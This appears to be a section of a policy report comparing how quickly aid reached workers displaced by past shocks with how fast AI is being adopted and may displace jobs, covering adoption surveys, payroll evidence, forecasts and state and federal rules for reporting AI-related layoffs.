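The US response to COVID-19 is the strongest counterexample to the claim that help comes late. The president declared a national emergency on March 13, 2020, and within two weeks Congress had created three new unemployment programs. One added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit. Another added 13 weeks for people who had used up their regular benefits. The third, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered the self-employed and others excluded from regular unemployment insurance, including people Extended Benefits could not have helped.

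Recognition took almost no time. New unemployment claims rose from a little over 200,000 a week in February to about 6 million a week by the end of March, and shops and restaurants had visibly closed. There was little argument over who deserved help, because governments had ordered many of the closures. Decision delay, which accounts for much of the 3-year middle estimate for TAA, was about two weeks.

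Start-up and claim delays shrank less. The programs were run by state agencies, whose funding NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* describes as the lowest in 50 years. The agencies also had outdated computers and few staff on site. Most states were paying the extra $600 by late April because they could add it to benefits they already paid. Many did not start paying self-employed people until May because this required a new program for people with no employer wage records. Anthropic notes that states took months to implement emergency extensions.

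Many states' old systems could not easily have raised each person's benefit to a set percentage of her previous wage, so Congress chose a flat amount. As a result, most recipients got more than they had earned at work, while better-paid workers still lost income.

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance was also vulnerable to fraud. At first, applicants only had to declare that the pandemic had put them out of work. Congress did not require proof of past work until December 2020. Applicants could also claim benefits for weeks going back to late January 2020, so one false application could bring in thousands of dollars. Organized criminals used stolen identities to apply in many states. GAO later estimated that fraud took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

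Careful checking would have stopped some of this, but it would also have kept honest applicants waiting when many had no other income. States could have eased that trade-off with systems that automatically checked identities and compared claims with other states, but they would have needed to build them before the emergency.

Congress was slower to replace the $600 weekly supplement than to create it. The supplement ended in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%, and Congress did not approve a replacement, of $300 a week, until late December. In between, the president used disaster relief money to pay for a supplement that lasted about six weeks. The original law set an end date instead of tying the payments to the unemployment rate, so when they ran out, people had to wait for a new decision.

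### What the faster programs had in common

| Program | Money set aside in advance | Had to show why the job went | Existing way to deliver help | Sudden, visible shock | Usual time to first help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coalfield programs | No | No | Mostly no | No | 8 years or more after the strike |
| European fund | No | Yes, until 2021 | Yes | Sometimes | Up to about 16 months for EU money |
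| Swedish councils | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | During the notice period |
| German short-time work | Yes | Only that the loss is temporary | Yes | In 2009 and 2020 | Next payday |
| US programs of 2020 | No | On paper only | Partly | Yes | Weeks to months |

Compensation for job loss can therefore arrive quickly. It was slow where a government had to make a new decision after the jobs were lost, unless the emergency was obvious enough to force one. Germany and Sweden mostly avoided that decision by having funds and rules already in place. The United States decided quickly in 2020 because the shock was so visible, but took five months to renew the supplement once the sense of emergency had faded.

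Removing the requirement to show what caused a job loss helps speed up aid, but it is not enough by itself. The British coalfields had no such requirement for individual workers, and the European fund broadened the causes it accepted in 2021 but kept case-by-case approval. However the decision to give aid is made, a working delivery system also matters. German employers could pay their staff through payroll, while American states had to build part of their system during the crisis.

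These are only five cases, and they differ in much more than speed. Germany and Sweden have strong unions and well-staffed employment services, which the United States could not copy by passing a law. Short-time work and the 2020 programs also responded to a shock that most people expected to end, and voters may be less willing to pay for generous help when the jobs are not coming back.

Industrial decline is also rarely sudden. British coal shrank over decades and the China shock lasted about twenty years, so there was no single month in which legislators had to act on either. Sweden's job security councils can respond to gradual losses because each worker's notice of redundancy is enough to start help. But nobody gets a notice when a company shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled.

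## Diffusion speed: how fast AI is being adopted and is forecast to displace work

Whether AI displaces workers faster than help can reach them depends on the speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology from first adoption through intensive use to changes in how many people are employed. Help that takes three years to arrive will miss only the first people affected if job losses build up over two decades, but many more if most of the losses come within five years.

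Estimates of how fast AI is spreading differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best AI score on a test of freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. Over roughly the same period, the share of US businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 25%. Layoffs that employers attributed to AI hit a monthly record in May 2026 and had almost stopped by October.

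### Five things that forecasts often merge

- **Capability** is what AI can do, usually as measured in a test.
- **Adoption** is whether a business uses AI at all.
- **Intensity** is how much of the work people do with it or hand over to it.
- **Exposure** is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.
- **Job loss** is how many fewer people have jobs as a result.

Any of these can change without the others. Suppose a gas company employs 100 people to answer customer calls. A new AI model can resolve billing disputes, so capability has risen, but the company can't use the model because its billing records are in an old system that the model can't read. The next year, the company buys a simple chatbot. It now counts as an adopter, although the chatbot only tells people the office hours and handles 2% of inquiries. Later, all 100 employees start using AI throughout the day to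 look up company policies and write notes after each call. Intensity is now high, but the company still employs 100 people.

Exposure has not changed. Researchers usually rate it from a list of the tasks in an occupation, so a customer service job gets the same rating at this company as at one that has never bought AI.

Now suppose AI takes over 40% of the calls completely. If the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 60 people. But if customers call more often because they no longer have to wait, and calls rise by half to 15,000, employees still have 9,000 to answer and the company needs 90. Even a cut to 60 might not require layoffs. If 30% of the staff quit each year and the company doesn't replace them, it will reach 60 in about a year and a half.

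### What AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed, including work in architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that can carry out a long task without step-by-step instructions, gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

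The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about 6 of the 230 that count toward the score. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 95 projects. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so a company that hasn't switched to the newest model may get half as much out of AI as one that has.

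The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelancing platform. It leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to other people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. Most employees also spend part of their week on tasks that nobody would write up as a separate project.

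Companies also need to check which of the AI's projects are good enough. Suppose a company has 100 projects of 11.5 hours each, tries AI on all of them, and spends two hours checking each result. It spends 200 hours on checking and then about 680 hours on redoing the 59 failures. This saves about 24% of the original 1,150 hours, compared with 41% if checking took no time.

### How many businesses and workers use it

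The broadest US measure of adoption is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. In the latest results, 25.0% said they had, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so growth has sped up since the spring.

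Comparisons over longer periods are difficult because the survey question has changed. Until November 2025, it covered only AI used in producing goods or services, so a factory that used AI only for bookkeeping wasn't counted. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. It isn't yet clear whether this has affected the answers. The response rate is also low, at around 10% between November 2025 and February 2026, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) note in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, though about 117,000 businesses still responded.

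The headline adoption rate counts every business equally, regardless of size. In October, about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Over the winter, the 18% of firms that used AI employed 32% of workers.

Other estimates are much higher because they come from different groups. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses paid for an AI product in September, based on payment data from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers probably adopt new software sooner than most firms. Some employees also use AI that their employer hasn't adopted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*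 (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in late 2025, when only about 18% of firms had adopted AI of any kind.

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracks how often US employees use AI in their jobs. The table adds earlier results from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
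|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Daily use of AI grew by more than half in a year, while occasional use grew by less than a fifth. Many of the daily users probably used it occasionally before. Daily use ranges from 8% in the lowest industry to 44% in technology.

### How much work it does

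Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, about a fifth of a full-time job, but they accounted for more than half of the reported savings. Most workers (55%) did not use AI even once a month. People's estimates of their own time savings may be quite inaccurate. The executives in the Yotzov survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

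Use within companies is also narrow. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of firms that use AI have it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds use it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms have cut jobs because of it. But firms that use AI in more functions or have invested more in it are more likely to have cut jobs. Whether individual workers use AI makes no clear difference once those two factors are taken into account. These are correlations, but they suggest that job losses will depend more on how many firms reorganize around AI than on how many try it.

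### Electricity, personal computers and the internet

Factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, as the economic historian Paul David describes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but by 1899 electric motors made up slightly less than 5% of the mechanical power capacity in US factories. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

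One reason was that an electric motor did little good in a factory designed for steam. A steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with one large motor left these in place. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work. Owners often waited to do this until they needed a new building anyway.

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet, which both spread faster than electricity. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 39% of US adults under 65 were using it within two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers had done so three years after the first mass-market model.

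Use at work is a closer comparison for jobs. Alan Krueger's *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1993) reports that about 25% of US workers used a computer at work in 1984 and 37% in 1989, a rise of about 2.5 percentage points a year. Daily AI use rose more than twice as fast, by 6 points in the year to August 2026. However, employers had to buy computers for several thousand dollars each, whereas people can quickly try AI on a computer or phone they already have. Reorganizing a company around AI still means changing its procedures, contracts and staffing, which could take as long as it did with earlier technologies.

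### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed US evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compares employment changes across the groups within each age range.

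They find no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than in the other three, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

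This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they laid more of them off. Separation rates, which cover everyone who leaves a job for any reason, fell for young workers at least as much where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Most of the people affected therefore never held the jobs they missed out on, so they do not count as displaced.

It is less certain that AI caused the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and might have hurt the same occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, both with and without the adjustment.

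Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation matters more, halving the figure to 9 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together brings it to 8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI, or AI may be best at what people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also followed different paths during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

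Studies from France and Canada agree that young people are finding it harder to get hired, but not on how much of that is due to AI. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, which Head Topics covered in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy is a more natural explanation than AI for a decline across both kinds of jobs.

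They also disagree about age. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs research in which workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, with a new job taking about five weeks longer to find. This can be consistent with the payroll data, because Goldman's economists looked at people who had been laid off, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted everyone employed in an occupation. Young people may be the least likely to get a job exposed to AI, and older people may suffer most when they lose one.

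Call centers are a useful test because AI can already do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), puts global call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a decline of about 2% a year after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The Philippines, where call centers are a major employer, had not followed the global trend by 2025. Its contact center and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year, according to an industry association count reported by The Straits Times (2026).

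The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI has varied widely from month to month. US employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, and for only 1,265 in October. Economic conditions have since overtaken AI as the most common reason employers give for job cuts this year. These announcements can overstate AI's effect, since an executive might blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales. They can also understate it, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce.

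Goldman's economists had estimated by June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year, after allowing for the jobs it creates there. Data center construction has more than offset these losses for now, with about 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than the usual trend would predict. But those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off graphic designers can retrain as electricians in time to get one.

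### What forecasters expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment was then about 4% in a labor force of about 170 million, so such a rise would put roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. It had not happened by late 2026, but his forecast runs until 2030.

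Goldman's economists estimate a similar number, spread over a longer time. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their October estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition. In June they had described this as 15 million workers over a decade. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. It counts people who lose their jobs, many of whom would find new ones, so unemployment would rise by much less than 9 percentage points.

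They do not expect the losses to come at a steady pace. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady during past expansions, fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. One explanation is that companies put off reorganizing while business is good and do it when they need to cut costs. If half of the 15 million losses came in a two-year recession, 3.75 million jobs would be lost in each of those years, two and a half times the ten-year average. The lull in AI layoffs may therefore not last. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

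Executives in the Yotzov survey expected much smaller job losses, predicting that AI would cut employment at their own firms by an average of 0.7% over three years. The same cut across all US employers would be about 1.1 million jobs. Employees at similar firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Nine in ten executives said AI had not yet affected jobs or productivity, so most were predicting an effect they had not seen. They also answered before the models of late 2026 came out.

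The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster change, but mainly in capability. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless a substantial deliberate slowdown prevents it. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading lab. It had already shortened its forecasts in the spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

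An AI company could reach that point while most other employers had hardly changed. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. Much office work is open-ended. For example, a manager can't run a test to find out whether a reorganization plan is good.

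The AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues disagree mainly about whether much better AI would remove the obstacles inside organizations. An AI that could redesign a company's procedures and connect its old computer systems might speed up the kind of reorganization that took factories decades when they switched to electric power. But it couldn't by itself change licensing laws, end long contracts or make a cautious board of directors approve the changes.

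### How earlier forecasts did

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting many kinds of events) and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected more progress than most people, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on the difficult mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

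Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared predictions for 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a math benchmark, was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. But on a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI, but now they slightly underestimate it. TechInformed describes a government study that compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 their predictions were about right, and the latest Census figure for AI use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

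Forecasts of job losses have much less of a track record. Test scores and adoption rates are available within months, but Amodei's forecast can't be fully scored until 2030 and Goldman's not until the 2030s. Goldman has also revised its forecast, raising its central estimate from 6–7% of workers in August 2025 to 9% in June 2026 without changing its assumption about productivity. The errors in capability forecasts are a good reason to take fast scenarios seriously, but they are weaker evidence that job losses will come sooner than expected, because companies might take years to use what the models can already do.

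### Three cases for the speed of job loss

The three cases below describe how long job losses might take, measured from the point when 10% of the eventual losses have happened to the point when 90% have. Leaving out the first and last tenths avoids arguments about exactly when the process began or ended. The cases concern only speed, and the eventual total could be large or small in any of them. For scale, the middle column applies Goldman's estimate of 15 million lost jobs to all three, so 12 million job losses fall between the 10% and 90% points.

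| Time from 10% to 90% of losses | Average losses per year in that period | Who would be most likely to defend it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 600,000 | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
| 10 years | 1.2 million | Goldman's economists |
| 5 years | 2.4 million | Amodei and the AI Futures Project |

None of these people has endorsed the exact figure next to their name. Kapoor and colleagues give no number of years, but 20 is a reasonable reading of their view that organizations set the pace. Twenty years would still be faster than factory electrification. Electric motors went from 5% to 50% in two decades, which implies about 30 years from 10% to 90% if they spread along a symmetrical S-shaped curve.

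The 10-year case follows Goldman's forecast that 15 million workers will be displaced over a decade. A recession could concentrate much of that displacement in two or three years, so the 10-year average may understate the peak rate of job losses.

The 5-year case requires AI to become able to do most office work within the next few years, as the AI Futures Project expects, and employers to then reorganize much faster than they did for electricity or computers. Amodei's warning implies both. The evidence on jobs so far fits the slower cases better, but the payroll data end in June 2026, when the best publicly available models were considerably weaker than those of November.

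If AI eventually eliminates close to 15 million jobs, losses have probably not reached the 10% point, or 1.5 million, in any of the three cases. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, which is 1.4% of 15 million. Including jobs that employers cut by not hiring would raise that share, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

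## Where the comparison between imports and AI holds and where it fails

The estimates of how late help arrives come mostly from job losses caused by imports, so they apply to AI only as far as the two shocks are alike. Imports and AI can both make a country richer while leaving some of its people worse off. Andrew Dunn, a law student at Harvard, argues on those grounds that an "AI Adjustment Assistance" program could borrow TAA's benefits. But how quickly such a program could help would depend on practical matters, such as whether officials can identify the people affected and work out why they are jobless.

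### Losses by occupation, not by town

Chinese imports did the most damage in towns where one kind of factory employed a large share of workers. Exposure to AI depends on occupation, and exposed occupations such as office work exist in every town.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated which exposed workers would find it hardest to get another job. They took an existing rating of how much AI language models could speed up the work in each of 356 occupations. They then scored each occupation's "adaptive capacity" by averaging four measures:

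(savings + transferable skills + local job density − share of workers aged 55 or over) / 4

Each measure is the number of standard deviations an occupation is above or below the average. The final score is a percentile, so workers in an occupation that scores 75 are better placed than three-quarters of all workers.

Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-average scores for capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million work in occupations that are in both the most exposed quarter and the least adaptable quarter, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings report on the same research (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). About 86% of these 6.1 million are women, and about 5 million are office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries.

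The figure of 6.1 million is sensitive to the cutoff, which the country's 965,000 receptionists narrowly missed. Another version of the study, which Manning and Aguirre published as a book chapter, covers 300 occupations and finds only 3.3 million vulnerable workers. The 2.5 million general office clerks score just below the cutoff, so they could account for most of the difference.

These workers are spread fairly evenly across the country. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, they make up 3.9% of the workforce on average, and in 90% of areas the share is between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest share is 6.9%, less than twice the average. By contrast, the zone around Hickory had about five times the average exposure to Chinese imports. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in spread is large. The areas with the highest shares of vulnerable workers are mainly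 college towns, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals, such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. San Jose and Seattle have below-average shares.

Help is easier to deliver when job losses are spread across the country. Under TAA, large layoffs could overwhelm rural job centers, whereas dispersed losses would send a few more people to each center. A clerk who loses her job in a town with an otherwise healthy economy can also apply to other employers there, and her house probably keeps its value.

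Spreading the losses across many areas also makes them harder to notice. Suppose an area has 100,000 workers, 3,900 of them in the vulnerable group, and a third of that group lose their jobs over two years. That is 1,300 people, or 1.3% of the workforce, and some will have found new jobs before the last ones are laid off. If the same thing happens everywhere, no area stands out, so legislators would have no equivalent of Hickory to point to, and a trigger that compares local unemployment with the national rate would never activate. A trigger based on the national rate would detect the losses better.

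Moving would also help less. A furniture worker could in theory have moved to a city where other industries were growing, but a payroll clerk who moves will probably find employers there using the same software. Manning and colleagues warn that their scores are based mainly on evidence from local job losses, when similar work was still available elsewhere. If AI reduces demand for a whole group of related occupations at once, a worker's savings and skills may matter less than how many jobs are left.

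### Jobs that employers never fill

When a factory closes, its workers apply for unemployment insurance, which gives the state a record of who lost a job. The US evidence on young workers so far points more to reduced hiring than to layoffs, and reduced hiring creates no such record.

Nina, a hypothetical graduate, finishes a marketing degree in May 2026. A nearby insurance company used to hire 20 marketing trainees every summer, but AI now drafts most of its advertising, and this year it hires five. Nina applies there and to dozens of other companies, and in December she is still looking for work. Her only earnings, from a campus job she gave up in the spring, are below her state's minimum for unemployment insurance.

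- **Unemployment insurance** turns her down because she has too little recent work.
- **Extended Benefits** go only to people who have used up regular UI, however high unemployment is in her state.
- **TAA** would not cover her even if Congress revived it and extended it to AI, because she was never on the company's payroll.
- **Wage insurance** can't help her, because she has no old wage to compare with a new one.

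A worker who loses her job counts as unemployed in official statistics for as long as she keeps applying for work. If she takes a job in a café, she counts as employed, and if she goes back to school and stops looking, she drops out of the unemployment rate.

A test of whether AI caused a rejection could not work for a job applicant, even with perfect records. If 400 people applied to an insurance company and it rejected 395, when it would have rejected 380 in any other year, AI would account for the other 15 rejections, but nobody could identify which applicants those were.

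Imports also did much of their damage by keeping young people out of manufacturing, and TAA offered those young people nothing. The comparison holds here, but reduced hiring of young people, a neglected part of the China shock, may be the main part of the job losses from AI, at least at first.

Missing a first job can have lasting effects. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years afterwards. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports Senate testimony by Ken Clark, who runs a workforce organization in Indianapolis. Clark considers the loss of jobs where people gain experience a greater long-term risk than widespread unemployment. However, a new graduate usually has no mortgage or children to support and has decades to catch up, unlike a 55-year-old secretary who loses her job.

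Governments can choose to cover people like Nina. In Denmark, graduates can draw unemployment benefits without ever having had a full-time job if they completed a state-supported course of at least 18 months and meet residence and language conditions, according to *Unemployment benefits for recent graduates* by CA, one of the insurance funds that pay these benefits. Someone who joined a fund as a student at least a year earlier can receive them from the first day of unemployment after finishing, according to another fund's guide, Akademikernes A-kasse's *Applying for unemployment benefits as a new graduate*. The benefits last for at least a year within a two-year period.

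The closest American proposal is in NELP's *Why Today's Graduates Need a Jobseekers' Allowance*, which calls for up to $250 a week for up to six months, or about $6,500 in all. The allowance would also cover self-employed people and parents returning to work, and applicants would not have to show that AI caused their unemployment. It is part of the bill to revise Extended Benefits, which Congress has not passed.

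Missing jobs therefore make timely help harder, because officials don't see the harm and existing programs have no way to pay for it. California came close to fixing the first problem. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier drafts of a state bill would have made employers notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, or pay up to $500 a day. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The final law only requires a state agency to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

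### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Customs officials record imports by product and country of origin, so anyone can look up how much Chinese furniture entered the United States in 2003. No comparable record exists for AI. Even with customs records, TAA investigators sometimes took months to connect imports to a particular employer's layoffs.

Suppose an insurance company with 100 claims handlers loses a tenth of its customers in the same year that AI takes over a fifth of the work on each claim. It now needs 72 handlers (100 × 0.9 × 0.8), so it cuts 28 jobs. If the customers left first, their leaving accounts for 10 of the lost jobs and AI for 18. If AI came first, it accounts for 20 and the loss of customers for 8. The company may not know which split is right, and it can't say which of the 28 people lost their jobs to AI.

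AI can cause job losses at companies that don't use it. A translation agency might close because its clients now translate their own documents with a chatbot. TAA investigators could survey a company's customers about imports, but that took time.

New York asks employers whether automation contributed to large layoffs. Its version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to give 90 days' notice of these layoffs, and since March 2025 the notice form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation." An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked the box, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

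It's hard to believe this is accurate. If only one in twenty of those companies had cut jobs because of AI, about eight should have ticked the box. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports, using Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures, that employers nationwide cited AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. AI-related cuts picked up in November after three quiet months, and insurers and makers of consumer products were among the companies announcing them. A few very large layoffs can make up most of the jobs cut, so the share of companies citing AI could be much smaller than 21%, but at least one of them was probably in New York.

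National Law Review suggests that employers might leave the AI checkbox on New York's WARN form blank because the state changed the form but not the law behind it. Employers may not know whether they have to answer or whether AI must be the only cause of the layoffs. Even lawyers describe the question differently, since *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls it mandatory.

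Incentives probably matter as well. A company may sound efficient when it tells investors it is replacing staff with AI, but saying so on a government form gains it nothing and could bring bad publicity. Employers were more forthcoming under TAA, when an admission helped their former workers, and often filed the petitions themselves. If reporting AI as a cause entitled workers to benefits, more employers would presumably report it, including some whose layoffs had little to do with AI.

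Many layoffs never appear on the form. New York generally requires a notice when an employer lays off at least 25 full-time workers who make up at least a third of a site's staff, or at least 250 regardless of their share. A company could therefore dismiss 200 of the 700 people at an office without filing a notice.

California's law requires more detail, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must give the number of jobs, their occupations and locations, the tasks to be automated and the type of system. The employer still decides whether AI was a substantial cause.

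The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would create a national count by requiring publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining for reasons "substantially due" to AI. The Department of Labor would decide which private companies also had to report. Employers would have to report within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the department would have to publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end. A layoff on January 2 might not appear in the figures until the end of May, almost five months later. The bill doesn't define "substantially" and contains no penalty for failing to report.

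It would also count positions that employers leave unfilled because of AI, but only if someone held the position during the previous quarter. If the insurance company creates new trainee posts each summer but creates 15 fewer this year, it might have nothing to report.

New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, but the governor had not signed it as of late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

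| Rule | Status | What employers report | Jobs left unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox | In use since March 2025 | Whether automation contributed to a large layoff | Not counted |
| California SB 951 | Signed September 2026 | Details of mass layoffs, closures and relocations caused by AI | Not counted |
| Clarity Act | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in 2026 | Layoffs, hires and retraining due to AI, every quarter | Counted if occupied in the previous quarter |
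| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | Jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, every year | Counted if the employer chose not to refill them because of AI |

All four rely on employers to judge what AI caused. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

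Officials could instead measure job losses without determining the cause. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told the Senate hearing that employers should add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. States could then see if, for example, payroll clerks' jobs were disappearing, whatever reason employers gave. Dunn suggests enrolling workers in benefits automatically when their employer files a layoff notice, which would remove the petition that delayed many TAA claims. This would work for large layoffs but wouldn't help a clerk dismissed on her own.

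The difficulty of proving what caused a job loss makes timely help much harder to provide if eligibility depends on the cause, as it did under TAA, but hardly matters otherwise.

### Retraining while AI keeps improving

The surge in Chinese imports had leveled off by about 2010, but AI may keep taking over new kinds of work for much longer because its abilities are still improving quickly.

A slow response would be less damaging in one way if job losses from AI continued for many years. TAA's coverage widened in 2009, after most of the factory job losses had already happened. If AI displaces workers steadily for 20 years, a program that takes three years to set up will miss the first workers but be ready for most of the rest, assuming Congress keeps renewing it.

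The harder problem is what to train people for. A payroll clerk who starts a typical two-year TAA course in January 2027 will finish at the end of 2028, and the AI Futures Project thinks AI may well outperform top experts at virtually all tasks by then. Even if that forecast is a decade too early, her new occupation has to last for years after she graduates to make up for the earnings she gave up while training.

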